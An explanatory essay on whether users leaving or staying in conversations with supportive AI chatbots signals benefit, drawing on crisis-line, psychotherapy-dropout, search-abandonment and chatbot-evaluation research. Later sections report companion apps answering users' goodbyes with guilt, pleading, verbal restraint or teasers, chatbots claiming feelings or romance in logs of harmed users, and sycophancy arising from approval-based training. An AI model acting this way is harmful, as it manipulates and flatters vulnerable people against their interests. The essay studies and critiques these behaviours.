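To score a moment, a language model first writes ten replies that a counsellor might plausibly send. The researchers had trained this model on 10,000 of the service's conversations. A second model, the forecaster, then estimates how likely the texter is to disengage eventually after each of the ten replies. The score is the variance of the ten estimates:

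PIV*ₖ* = Var[ *P*(disengagement | *u*₁, …, *uₖ*, *u*′) ]

Here *u*₁ to *uₖ* are the messages so far, and *u*′ is one of the simulated replies. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose a texter writes that she doesn't know what to do any more. The forecaster estimates the risk of disengagement at 0.3 after five of the simulated replies and at 0.7 after the other five. The mean is 0.5 and every estimate is 0.2 away from it, so the variance is 0.2², or 0.04. Now suppose she has only mentioned how long she has felt low, and the estimates are 0.48 and 0.52. The mean is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.02², or 0.0004. The first moment is therefore a hundred times more pivotal, although her average risk is the same at both.

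The score can only be as good as the forecaster, which predicted the outcome correctly for 73% of conversations. Guessing would get about half right, since the researchers used equal numbers of each outcome. This accuracy is useful for a difficult task, but more than a quarter of the predictions were wrong.

There is some evidence that the score identifies moments counsellors find difficult. Counsellors took an average of 102.0 seconds to reply at the tenth of moments scored most pivotal and 94.5 seconds at the tenth scored least pivotal. Replies at the most pivotal moments were not significantly longer, so extra typing does not explain the delay. A simpler score, which measured only how much the ten simulated replies differed from one another, showed no significant difference in response time. One of the researchers also judged 20 pairs of moments and agreed with the score on 16, although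 an outside judge would have been a stronger test.

The researchers then compared the forecasts with what happened. After the counsellor replied at a pivotal moment, the predicted risk of disengagement tended to fall in successful conversations and rise in abandoned ones. In both groups, the change tended to be larger the more pivotal the moment was. This does not necessarily mean that the counsellor's skill at these moments determined the outcome.

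The researchers caution that they have not shown cause and effect, and there is a statistical reason to agree. Suppose the risk of abandonment is 50%, and the next exchange is equally likely to move it to 30% or 70%. If the forecasts are accurate, the risk will have risen in 70% of the conversations that end in abandonment and fallen in the other 30%. Across all the conversations that end in abandonment, the average rise is 8 percentage points (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20). If the risk could only have moved to 48% or 52%, the average rise would be less than a tenth of a point.

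Accurate forecasts would therefore produce this pattern regardless of what had changed the risk. The counsellor's reply could have changed it, but so could the texter's own state of mind. The researchers measured the new risk after the texter's next message, so their figure reflects what both people wrote.

Predicting abandonment is still useful to a crisis service, because a counsellor can do very little once a texter has left. Warnings that bring in a supervisor could be valuable even if many are false. But preventing abandonment is a narrower goal than helping someone. The researchers call their use of "successful" and "unsuccessful" "necessarily narrow", and recommend measuring outcomes closer to the texter's wellbeing, including some after the conversation.

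### Whether abrupt departures follow worse conversations

Fu and colleagues went further by checking whether people who left Open Up abruptly had been getting more distressed. In 28.6% of the 6,207 first visits they studied, the user left without signalling it or agreeing with the counsellor to stop. GPT-4 labelled each of the user's messages as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers divided every session into five equal parts to see how the tone changed.

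The sessions followed three patterns. In 63.1%, the user's messages became more negative and then recovered. In 18.9% they improved steadily, and in 18.0% they deteriorated. Among users who left abruptly, the odds of deteriorating rather than recovering were 9.76 times those of other users, after adjustment for factors such as initial distress and the main problem.

This is the best support in these studies for treating abandonment as a bad sign, but the method may exaggerate the association. Most of the recovery in tone came in the last two fifths of a session, and GPT-4 was expected to label thanks as positive. Someone who leaves without a goodbye sends no closing thanks, so their session is less likely to show a recovery even if they felt the same as a user who stayed to say thank you. Cutting the last few messages from every session, as the Crisis Text Line researchers did, would show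 how much of the association remains.

Users who improved steadily and users who deteriorated both tended to have shorter sessions than users whose tone dipped and recovered. A short session could therefore come from a user who was improving or from one who was deteriorating, which is a reason to record how a session ended as well as how long it lasted.

None of this applies to people who leave almost immediately, because Fu and colleagues excluded sessions with fewer than four exchanges, which made up 67.4% of their original sessions.

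### Simulated users who walk out

Testing a chatbot on people in distress is slow and raises ethical problems, so some researchers now simulate them. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 language models using 100 user profiles, each with a personality, a problem and a goal. After every reply from the chatbot, a language model writes the user's private thoughts and then the user's next message. A second model later rates the whole conversation from that user's point of view.

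Each conversation can last up to 15 turns, but the simulated user may end it sooner with a phrase such as "Goodbye", "That's all" or "I don't want to continue". Ye and colleagues count an early ending as a failure of the chatbot. They plot a survival curve for each model, which shows the share of its conversations still going after each turn. Simulated users generally stayed longer with models that had better ratings.

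Letting the simulated user leave is better than rating replies one at a time. Ye and colleagues give the example of a perfectionist who has failed a presentation and is told not to be too hard on herself. An outside judge may find the reply kind, while she feels it dismisses her sense of responsibility. If she leaves after the third such reply, the simulation records a problem that the outside judge would miss.

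But a satisfied user might also say "That's all". One chatbot might help 60 of its 100 users settle on a plan by turn six, after which those 60 thank it and leave. Another might help none of its 100 users settle on a plan but keep 90 of them talking until turn 15. The survival curves would rank the second chatbot higher.

Ye and colleagues' instructions make it likely that their simulated users will leave mainly because of poor support. The instructions allow the user to end the conversation if it does not want to continue, and the sample thoughts they supply for a bad reply include not wanting to go on. The samples for a good reply include feeling understood and feeling slightly better, but no sample shows a user who has had enough help and is ready to stop. The simulated users' reasons for leaving are thus largely the designers' assumptions, and a survival curve cannot show that real people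 leave for the same reasons.

The match between ratings and survival is weak confirmation for a similar reason. The simulated user's private thoughts influence both when it leaves and how the second model rates the conversation. The lowest score on Engagement, one of the ten rating scales, also describes a bored user with a strong desire to exit, so a wish to leave can lower both the rating and survival.

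Ye and colleagues compared their ratings with those of real people. Fifty participants discussed their own problems with five chatbots, producing 183 usable conversations. The participants' Engagement ratings correlated moderately (0.54) with those of Ye and colleagues' chosen judge model. This gives some support to the ratings but cannot test the survival curves, because participants had to stay for at least ten turns.

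Even in the simulation, longer conversations were not always better. Doubao-Pro, a Chinese model, became markedly more repetitive as conversations went on, and its other ratings fell slightly. Gemini-2.5-Pro declined less, and some of its ratings rose.

### Allowing a satisfied user to stop

A later study, *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), partly corrects this problem. Its simulated user can end a conversation before the 20-turn limit, either because the support is sufficient or because the chatbot can no longer help. But both endings use the same marker, so a count of early endings would still mix successes with failures.

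Yang and colleagues also kept the Engagement scale from *EmoHarbor*, with minor changes. Its lowest score is for a dull conversation that the user clearly wants to end, and its highest scores are for conversations that the user wants to continue or is eagerly exploring. A user who enjoyed the conversation, got what she needed and is ready to stop fits none of the five levels.

The researchers were mainly interested in users who are hard to help. Eight experienced counsellors played such people in conversations with existing chatbots, and the researchers used what they learned to build a simulated user who resists advice, reveals little and becomes upset easily. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 4.94 out of 5 for Engagement when the simulated user was ordinary and 1.82 when the user was difficult. Its score for improving the user's mood fell from 4.88 to 1.52.

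The two scores fell together, but the same language model assigned both after reading the same conversations, so this is only weak evidence that keeping difficult users engaged is linked to helping them. Across the eight chatbots that the counsellors had also rated, the model's Engagement scores correlated with theirs at 0.66, but its mood-improvement scores correlated at only 0.09. Yang and colleagues explain that the model gave every chatbot a very low mood score, which left almost no differences to compare. With only eight chatbots, both correlations are imprecise, and the one for mood is too weak to support using these scores to check whether engagement tracks benefit.

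## Evidence that leaving can mean the help has worked

People usually seek help because they want to stop needing it. A patient whose knee has recovered stops seeing the physiotherapist, and nobody takes this as a sign that the treatment failed. If emotional support works the same way, people will leave when it succeeds, and a developer who treats every departure as a failure will rate a supportive AI lower because of the users it has helped most.

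The error can even grow as the system gets better. Suppose that in one month a chatbot loses 20 of every 100 users because they are dissatisfied and another 20 because their trouble has passed. The developer then improves it, so that only 10 leave dissatisfied and 40 leave because their trouble has passed. Retention falls from 60% to 50%, although the chatbot has improved in both respects.

This argument holds even if many departures are failures, as long as a fair number are successes. Psychotherapy researchers have tested whether that is the case by following up some of the people who left therapy.

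### Patients who do not return after a first visit

Group Health Cooperative, a non-profit health plan with about 650,000 members in Washington and Idaho, regularly mailed surveys to patients who had seen one of its mental health providers. Researchers took the 2,666 completed surveys about a first psychotherapy visit between 2008 and 2010 and checked the plan's records to see who had returned. Of these patients, 906 (34%) had not returned to the same therapist within 45 days.

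On average, patients who did not return gave similar ratings to those who did. They rated their satisfaction at 8.28 out of 10, compared with 8.67 for returners, and their improvement at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 4.07. But non-returners were more likely to give ratings at either extreme. For satisfaction, 8% gave a rating between 0 and 4, compared with under 1% of returners, and 37% gave a perfect 10, compared with 31%. For improvement, 8% chose the lowest level, compared with 2% of returners, and 44% chose the highest, compared with 30%. Adjusting for age, sex, diagnosis and a few other characteristics made no meaningful difference.

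Turning the percentages for improvement into approximate numbers of patients makes the pattern easier to see.

| Self-rated improvement | Did not return | Returned | Share who did not return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | 72 | 35 | 67% |
| In between | 435 | 1,197 | 27% |
| Highest level | 399 | 528 | 43% |

About 400 of the 906 patients who did not return felt much better, so a rule that treated every non-return as a failure would misclassify them. Under a stricter definition of success, which requires top marks for satisfaction, improvement and the relationship with the therapist, the rule would still misclassify about 136 people (15%).

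Patients with the best results and patients with the worst were both more likely to leave than those in between. A developer could not correct for this by giving departures more or less weight, because a departure could reflect either result.

Among very unhappy patients, those who rated their satisfaction between 0 and 4, roughly four in five or more did not return. Yet they made up only 8% of the people who did not return, so a therapist cannot conclude that a patient was very unhappy just because she left.

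The survey is seriously limited because only about 40% of patients responded, and those who disliked their visit may have been less likely to do so. Group Health's earlier research found no significant bias of this kind but could not rule it out. Suppose that patients who did not come back for another visit also responded at a 40% rate, and that none of those who didn't respond would have given the highest improvement rating. The share of patients who did not come back but would have given that rating would then fall from 44% to about 18%, which is still substantial.

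Patients also reported their own improvement by answering a single question. Some may have recovered without help from the visit, and a few may have switched to another therapist. The survey also did not test whether the improvement lasted. So these figures are better evidence that leaving is not always a failure than that one visit is enough for lasting benefit.

### Why teenagers stopped going to therapy

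A survey like this gives little idea of why people stopped. *'I Just Stopped Going'* (O'Keeffe, Martin and colleagues, 2019) examined interviews with 32 adolescents who had dropped out of therapy for depression, and with the therapists of 26 of them. The adolescents had all taken part in IMPACT, a British trial that randomly assigned them to a brief psychosocial programme, cognitive behavioural therapy or short-term psychoanalytic psychotherapy. They counted as dropouts because they had ended therapy without their therapist's agreement.

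The researchers sorted the dropouts into three types. Eighteen were "dissatisfied" and had stopped because therapy was not helping. Ten "got what they needed" and had stopped because they felt better. The other four were "troubled", and their lives were too unstable for them to keep attending; one had no settled home.

Connor, aged 17, was among those who got what they needed. He linked his depression mainly to school and felt ready to stop therapy once he had finished there. By then, sessions put him in a worse mood because he had to find something to feel bad about. His therapist described him as reluctant and said he had simply stopped coming, but was not worried about him.

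Fiona, aged 13, was dissatisfied. She said talking to her therapist was like talking to "a brick wall", with silences that could last five minutes, and she had not felt comfortable saying so in the sessions. Her therapist reported that when Fiona left, she believed she was better, though the therapist doubted that Fiona's problems were resolved. Someone who read only the therapist's account might have put Fiona in the same group as Connor.

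O'Keeffe and her co-authors then compared the dropouts' depression scores with those of 67 adolescents who had completed therapy. They left out the four troubled dropouts because there were too few to analyse. Higher scores mean more severe depression. The approximate 95% margins of error below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Weeks after the start | Completers (67) | Got what they needed (10) | Dissatisfied (18) |
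|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7 ± 3.0 | 47.1 ± 7.9 | 47.7 ± 5.9 |
| 36 | 26.2 ± 3.3 | 17.2 ± 8.3 | 33.6 ± 7.1 |
| 52 | 23.2 ± 3.4 | 13.7 ± 9.4 | 28.3 ± 6.5 |
| 86 | 20.3 ± 3.2 | 12.8 ± 8.1 | 20.4 ± 6.1 |

The adolescents who got what they needed had the lowest scores at every follow-up, though they had not been noticeably less depressed at the start. There were only ten of them, so the uncertainty is large. The only statistically significant difference was between the two groups of dropouts at week 36 (*p* = 0.02). Neither group differed significantly from the completers at any point.

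Some of this difference was also likely from the start, because the researchers put adolescents in the got-what-they-needed group partly for saying that therapy had helped and that they no longer needed it. The researchers used interviews held after therapy, some of them about a year after the first ones, so people who had stayed well may have remembered their reasons for leaving more favourably. Still, the scores at least suggest that the adolescents who said they felt better were not just making excuses.

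Combining the dropouts would have hidden the difference. At week 36, the 28 dissatisfied and got-what-they-needed dropouts together averaged 27.7, close to the completers' 26.2. Such averaging may help explain a result from the wider trial. In *Prognostic Implications for Adolescents With Depression Who Drop Out of Psychological Treatment*, O'Keeffe, Martin and colleagues (2019) analysed 406 participants, of whom 169 had dropped out. The dropouts tended to report more symptoms, but the evidence was too weak to establish a link between dropping out and a worse outcome. Dropouts from adult therapy have more often done worse.

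By week 86, even the dissatisfied dropouts, for whom the therapy had not been working, had caught up with the completers. They may have found help elsewhere, or their depression may have lifted with time.

People's reasons for dropping out also differed by therapy. Of the 14 interviewed dropouts from psychoanalytic psychotherapy, 12 were dissatisfied and one had got what they needed. In the other two therapies combined, six of 18 were dissatisfied and nine had got what they needed. The numbers are small and cover only people who agreed to be interviewed, but they show a weakness in the comparison claim. Two versions of a chatbot could lose the same number of users, even if most left one because it had helped them and most left the other because it had not.

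### What happened before they left

If the reasons for leaving differ, the sessions beforehand may differ too. *When adolescents stop psychological therapy* (O'Keeffe, Martin and Midgley, 2020) covers 35 adolescents from the trial: 14 completers, 14 dissatisfied dropouts and seven dropouts who had got what they needed. The researchers rated recordings of selected sessions for the strength of the alliance between client and therapist, and for ruptures, or strains in that relationship.

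The completers and the dropouts who got what they needed had similar alliances with their therapists, who dealt with ruptures in similar ways. The dissatisfied dropouts had weaker alliances and more ruptures, which often went unresolved and which their therapists did more to cause. Some therapists barely responded to the adolescent, some persisted with an activity the adolescent had rejected, and some focused on risk in a way that conflicted with what the adolescent wanted.

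The psychologist Daryl Chow reproduces an extract from the study in which a girl called Riley says she is always tired. After a minute's silence, she asks whether she was meant to say something. She later tells the therapist that questions would make it easier to talk, but the therapist continues to say little and Riley withdraws further.

One group had only seven people, so similar ratings do not establish that the groups were the same. The result is still useful because it points to evidence that a count of departures leaves out. An adolescent who left after repeated unresolved strains probably had a different reason from one who left after sessions that were going well. Chatbot conversations may contain similar clues, although the signs of a rupture may look different there than in a therapist's office.

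### Two models of how much therapy is enough

If people leave once they have had enough help, that also changes how to interpret the length of therapy. Researchers have two competing models.

The dose-response model treats a session like a dose of medicine. Robinson, Delgadillo and Kellett (2019), in *The dose-response effect in routinely delivered psychological therapies*, trace it to a 1986 analysis of 2,431 cases, in which most improvement came in the early sessions, usually by the eighth, and later sessions added less and less. The usual formula for this curve is logarithmic:

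improvement = *a* + *b* × ln(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of sessions, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the data. Each extra session helps, but less than the one before. Each doubling of *n* adds the same benefit, so going from 8 sessions to 16 helps only as much as going from 1 to 2.

The good-enough-level model reverses the direction of cause. Clients improve at different speeds and stop when they have improved enough to be satisfied. If a client improves by *r* points per session and is content with an improvement of *L* points, the number of sessions is:

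*n* = *L* / *r*

Suppose two clients each want to improve by 10 points. One gains 5 points a session and stops after two sessions, while the other gains 1 point a session and stops after ten. Both improve by the same amount, so the number of sessions reflects how quickly each improved, not how much. The steady pace is a simplification, since the model does not require any particular pattern of change.

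Both models can produce the same curve when researchers average over everyone still in therapy. In the example, neither client slows down, but the average gain falls from 3 points per session in the first two sessions to 1 point per session afterward, because only the slower client remains.

Researchers can test which model is right by grouping clients according to how many sessions they attended. If the dose-response model is right, clients who attended more sessions should have better results. If the good-enough-level model is right, the groups should do about equally well, or those with more sessions should do worse because they include more people whom therapy is not helping.

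In *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration*, Barkham, Connell and colleagues (2006) compared recovery rates among 1,868 British primary care clients who attended between one and 12 sessions. Recovery meant improving by more than measurement error could explain and finishing with a score in the normal range. Among clients whose distress was in the clinical range at the start, 88% of those who attended one session recovered, compared with 62% of those who attended 12. The correlation between the number of sessions and the recovery rate was −0.91.

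This is striking support for the good-enough-level model, but Barkham and colleagues included only clients who had planned endings and filled in a questionnaire at the end of therapy. That excluded people who vanished after one session, who most resemble users who stop replying. The result therefore supports the view that an agreed early ending is usually a good sign, but developers cannot use it to assume the same when a user leaves without saying anything.

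### Where the evidence conflicts

Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Good-Enough Level (GEL) Literature*, found that the answer may depend on which clients are studied. They reviewed 15 studies and could combine five of them to estimate how the number of sessions relates to recovery. The overall correlation was −0.24, with a confidence interval from −0.70 to 0.36, so the true relation could have been anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive.

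In three of the five studies, which included only planned endings, longer therapy was associated with less recovery (a correlation of −0.63). In the other two, which did not specify how therapy had ended and so included dropouts, longer therapy was associated with more recovery (0.47). Bone and colleagues suggest that studies with dropouts contain more people who left before they had improved, which makes short therapies look less effective.

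That explanation is plausible, but the studies differed in other ways. The first three were British and the other two American, and some of the British services usually limited therapy to six sessions. Most of the correlations were also based on recovery rates for groups of clients rather than individual outcomes, which makes the relation look stronger than it would be among individuals.

The evidence on how fast clients improve is more consistent. All nine studies that examined it found that clients who attended fewer sessions improved faster overall. This fits the good-enough-level model, in which people who improve quickly have less reason to stay.

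However, one experiment in the review complicates that interpretation. It randomly assigned clients, most of them depressed, to either 8 or 16 sessions. By the eighth session, those assigned eight had improved more on a measure of depression than those assigned 16. Because the assignment was random, the difference can't be explained by faster-improving clients choosing shorter therapy. Perhaps knowing that therapy would end soon made clients or therapists work faster.

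Robinson and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of routine therapy, some of which overlapped, and found consistent support for the dose-response curve. They put the useful range at 4 to 26 sessions for most common problems. In the studies with the shortest recommended treatments, fewer than 10% of patients recovered in under four sessions. This percentage has a different denominator from Barkham and colleagues' figure of 88% after one session, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

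Early recovery can be common among people who agree to stop therapy early but still rare among everyone who starts. Suppose 1,000 people start therapy and 25 agree with their therapist to stop after one session. If 22 of those 25 have recovered, the recovery rate for one-session therapies with a planned ending is 88%, but only 2.2% of the people who started have recovered after one session.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that both models are partly right, and Bone and colleagues reach a similar view. People improve at different rates and tend to stop when they have had enough help, but most who improve do so within a fairly predictable number of sessions. Neither review can establish causation, because nearly all the studies observed ordinary services, where clients and therapists influenced how long therapy lasted.

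If the dose-response model is right, a user who stops talking to a supportive AI after two conversations has probably missed out on some help. If the good-enough-level model is right, heavy users will include many of the people the system is helping most slowly, so a developer who found that heavy users were no better off than light users could not conclude that the conversations were useless to the heavy users.

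### The duty to end therapy

Therapists' professional rules also treat ending therapy as part of good care. Standard 10.10 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), as given in The Trust's *Client Termination*, requires psychologists to stop when a client clearly no longer needs therapy, is unlikely to gain from it or is coming to harm by continuing. The association's *Ethics Committee Presents* programme for August 2026 includes a session on the current draft of a revised code.

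CRPO, the regulator of psychotherapists in Ontario, describes becoming independent of therapy as an important goal of therapy. It also requires therapists to discuss stopping with clients if therapy has not worked or no longer works.

Only one of the American standard's three reasons for ending therapy is that it has succeeded, so an ending doesn't necessarily mean the client has benefited. But the standard gives therapists a responsibility that conflicts with maximising continuation. A therapist who kept every client coming back indefinitely would probably be violating the standard. A chatbot trained to prolong use would learn to do the same, unless its developers also gave it an incentive to let people leave.

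### Good abandonment in web search

Search engineers had usually assumed that people who searched and clicked on nothing were dissatisfied. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that someone who searches for tomorrow's weather may read the forecast on the results page and leave with what they wanted. They called this "good abandonment".

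To estimate how common it was, the three Google researchers sampled searches that had no click and no further search within 24 hours. They judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. In the United States, they answered yes or maybe for 54.8% of abandoned searches on phones and 31.8% of those on computers. The lowest figure was 19.0%, for computers in Japan.

These figures are upper limits, because the researchers were judging whether a page could have met the need. They then checked the results that Google actually returned. On average, the page had clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of the potentially good cases on phones and 56% on computers. The researchers could not ask the people who searched, so these figures also depend on their judgement. They still concluded that it was a mistake to treat all abandonment as negative.

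Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues later tried to detect good abandonment automatically (*Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, 2016). They explain that measures based on clicks and time spent on a page miss people who are satisfied without clicking, so their system also used how people touched and moved around the screen. It identified good abandonment with 75% accuracy.

Success is harder to judge in emotional support than in search. An engineer can check whether a results page included a weather forecast, but no similar check can show whether a reply about a quarrel with a sister helped. The search evidence is useful mainly as a precedent, because the industry had relied on a behavioural signal and then found that the same behaviour could mean success.

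### People who leave too soon

Someone can feel better and still leave too soon. A person whose mood lifts after a good week may stop before she has learned how to handle a bad one. On this view, departures that look like successes at the time may be failures a few months later.

Some evidence supports this concern. Bone and colleagues describe a study of American students in which early leavers had improved in general wellbeing but not in symptoms or everyday functioning. People may start to feel better before their symptoms or functioning improve, and that may be enough to make them stop. The therapists of the adolescents who got what they needed also thought more therapy could have helped, and Connor's therapist suspected he might need therapy again.

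Lasting improvement may take longer than the first signs of recovery suggest. Robinson and colleagues describe a study that followed clients for about ten months. Clients needed 16 sessions to have a 50% chance of recovering and staying well, although the benefit of extra sessions began to level off after 8 to 12. But this is one study, and Robinson and colleagues call the wider evidence on how long improvement lasts "paltry". Few routine services check on people after treatment ends.

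The IMPACT results show no sign of widespread relapse. Among the adolescents who got what they needed, the average depression score kept falling, from 17.2 at week 36 to 12.8 at week 86. But this group had only ten people, and one or two could easily have relapsed even as the average fell.

Relapse would also make return a worse measure of benefit. A user who leaves too soon, gets worse and comes back a month later raises the app's return rate, while one who leaves at the same time and stays well lowers it.

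## Why people may keep talking without being helped

People have varied reasons for staying in a conversation, as they do for leaving one. Someone can go on reading bad news for an hour after it has stopped being useful, and a lonely person may keep talking to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to that evening. These examples suggest that continuation measures how well a conversation holds a person's attention. Helpful conversations often hold attention, but flattering, upsetting and unfinished ones can too.

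Researchers have studied two ways a supportive AI might keep people talking without helping them. It can make leaving harder, for example by making users feel guilty when they say goodbye. It can also be sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. People often confuse the two because a company that wants more use might be tempted by both, but they affect users differently, and removing one may not remove the other.

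### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The clearest evidence on chatbots making it harder for users to leave is in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a working paper by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a companion app built for wellbeing, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a much older chatbot. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations.

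The researchers then tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times for each app and classified the replies by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, gave none.

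The researchers identified six tactics for responding to a user's goodbye and tested five of them. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of the five tactics, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and the app's reply, then rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app.

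The table combines the results for the 1,000 goodbyes sent to the five apps, with shares calculated from the published percentages. The shares add up to more than 37.4% because a reply could use more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Example | Share of goodbyes | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 12.8% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
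| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 7.9% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 7.4% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 5.8% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraining the user in words | "No, you're not going" | 5.0% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as before | 1.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
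| None (comparison reply) | A plain farewell | | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |

All five tactics made people stay longer and write more. Hinting that the user would miss something had the largest effect, adding about 80 seconds and more than three messages. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the replies must have caused the difference.

Participants also rated how they had felt just after the reply. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with people sending a short, irritated answer. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. The result for guilt may be because people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. A user who has talked to the same companion for a year might feel guilty about leaving it.

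The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three quarters, the person said again that they wanted to leave. About 43% of the replies were polite. One participant offered to come back after eight that evening, even though the chatbot had just "grabbed" them by the arm. All these messages would count as continuation in a log, including those in which people asked to leave.

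Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a polite farewell after five or 15 minutes of conversation, and the hint worked equally well after both. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but barely changed expected enjoyment, which was 57 with the hint and 58 without it after the longer conversation. Someone who saw only the logs might have concluded that people preferred the version with the hint.

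These tactics probably account for a small part of the time people spend on companion apps. If users say goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and 37% of the replies to those goodbyes are manipulative, the tactics would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations and usually add a message or two. The test of the apps used a simulated user and very short conversations, and on some apps it used popular characters whose creators may have written them to be clingy. It therefore can't show that the companies planned these replies. The experiments are stronger evidence. They show that a developer can increase continuation without giving users anything they value, although they didn't measure distress or later benefit.

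Replies that pleaded with users or restrained them kept people writing but made them much more inclined to quit the app. A developer who tracked whether users returned, as well as how much they wrote, might therefore notice the harm. But the hint produced the most extra messages and no detectable rise in the intention to quit, so it would look like a success on both measures.

### Long conversations in the logs of harmed users

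Some techniques can hold attention throughout a conversation, not just at the end. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some of these people came to believe that they had discovered new physics or that their chatbot was conscious. One died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

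The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers drew up 28 features to look for, such as a declaration of romantic interest or a claim by the chatbot to have feelings, and a language model checked every message for them. They then tested whether messages with a given feature had more of the conversation still to come. For each feature, they fitted this regression:

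log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × feature + β₂ × position + error

Here *feature* is 1 if the message has the feature and 0 otherwise, and *position* is the fraction of the conversation already completed. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a β₁ of 0.7 means that messages with the feature have about twice as many messages after them (e^β₁ ≈ 2) as other messages at the same position.

Messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Claims by the chatbot to be sentient also predicted longer conversations, presumably by more than 50%. The paper's wording is "more than 50% as long", but the coefficient was positive.

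The regression can't establish that romance keeps people talking, because it compares messages at the same fraction of a conversation, which mostly amounts to comparing the conversations' total lengths. Suppose a message with no romantic content comes halfway through a conversation of 40 messages, and a romantic message comes halfway through a conversation of 100. The first has 20 messages after it and the second has 50, a ratio of 2.5. But the second conversation had also run for 50 messages before the romantic one, compared with 20 in the first. The result could therefore just mean that romance tends to occur in long conversations.

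Differences between users could produce the same pattern. Among users who supplied more than one conversation, the median conversation length ranged from 6 to 196 messages. If the users who wrote at length were also those who fell in love with the chatbot, romance would predict length even if it had no effect on it. The researchers allowed for repeated messages from the same user when they calculated margins of error, but that does not remove such differences. The influence may also run in both directions, because the chatbot was much more likely to express romantic interest after the user had done so.

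Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational. They studied only people who had reported harm, many of them from a support group, and had no comparison group of contented users. We therefore cannot use their results to estimate how often romantic talk leads to long conversations or harm among users in general.

Even so, the logs are good evidence that people can keep using a chatbot that is bad for them, contrary to a common defence of continuation as a proxy for benefit. These users sent tens of thousands of messages, in some cases over months, while their beliefs, relationships or careers suffered. One conversation ran to 5,067 messages. A developer who measured success by conversation length would have counted some of these people among the users the chatbot helped most.

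### How learning from approval produces sycophancy

Sycophancy can arise even if nobody is trying to increase use. Developers commonly show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot to write replies that this model scores highly. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

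Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. A standard reward model assumes that the probability of someone preferring reply A to reply B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose people choose an agreeable reply over a more challenging one 55% of the time. The gap between the two replies' scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers usually limit how far training can move the chatbot from its earlier behaviour. Under a common form of this limit, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(gap/β), where a smaller β means a weaker limit. If the chatbot originally gave each reply half the time and β is 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to about 7.4, so it now gives the agreeable reply 88% of the time, even though 45% of people preferred the other one.

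In that example, the two replies differ only in how agreeable they are. In practice, raters also reward accuracy and good advice, which can offset the advantage of agreeable replies. But when someone describes a quarrel, raters usually can't check who was right, so they are unlikely to mark down a reply for wrongly taking that person's side. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic.

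Engagement optimisation is an aim, while sycophancy is a way of replying. A developer who wants people to use a chatbot more may end up with one that flatters them, but may just as easily end up with one that leaves stories unfinished. Training on approval may also produce a chatbot that flatters, even if the developer never looks at how much people use it.

### Comfort, a new perspective and agreement

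In emotional support, sycophancy is hard to recognise because a good reply is usually kind too. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a supportive reply can do. It can soothe the user, reframe the situation by suggesting another way to see it, or endorse the user's account of what caused the trouble or who was to blame.

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister writes that her sister ruins every family occasion on purpose. The AI could soothe her by saying "That sounds exhausting," or reframe the quarrel by asking "Could she have been anxious about seeing everyone?" It could also endorse her view by saying "She can't stand it when you're happy," which adds a motive she had not mentioned. A single reply could easily soothe her and endorse her view, comforting her while making a reconciliation less likely.

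The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people were venting or asking for advice. They had GPT-5.6 answer each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other language models rated the replies on nine behaviours, which fell into the three groups. How much a reply soothed the user was almost unrelated to how much it endorsed their view (a correlation of 0.04).

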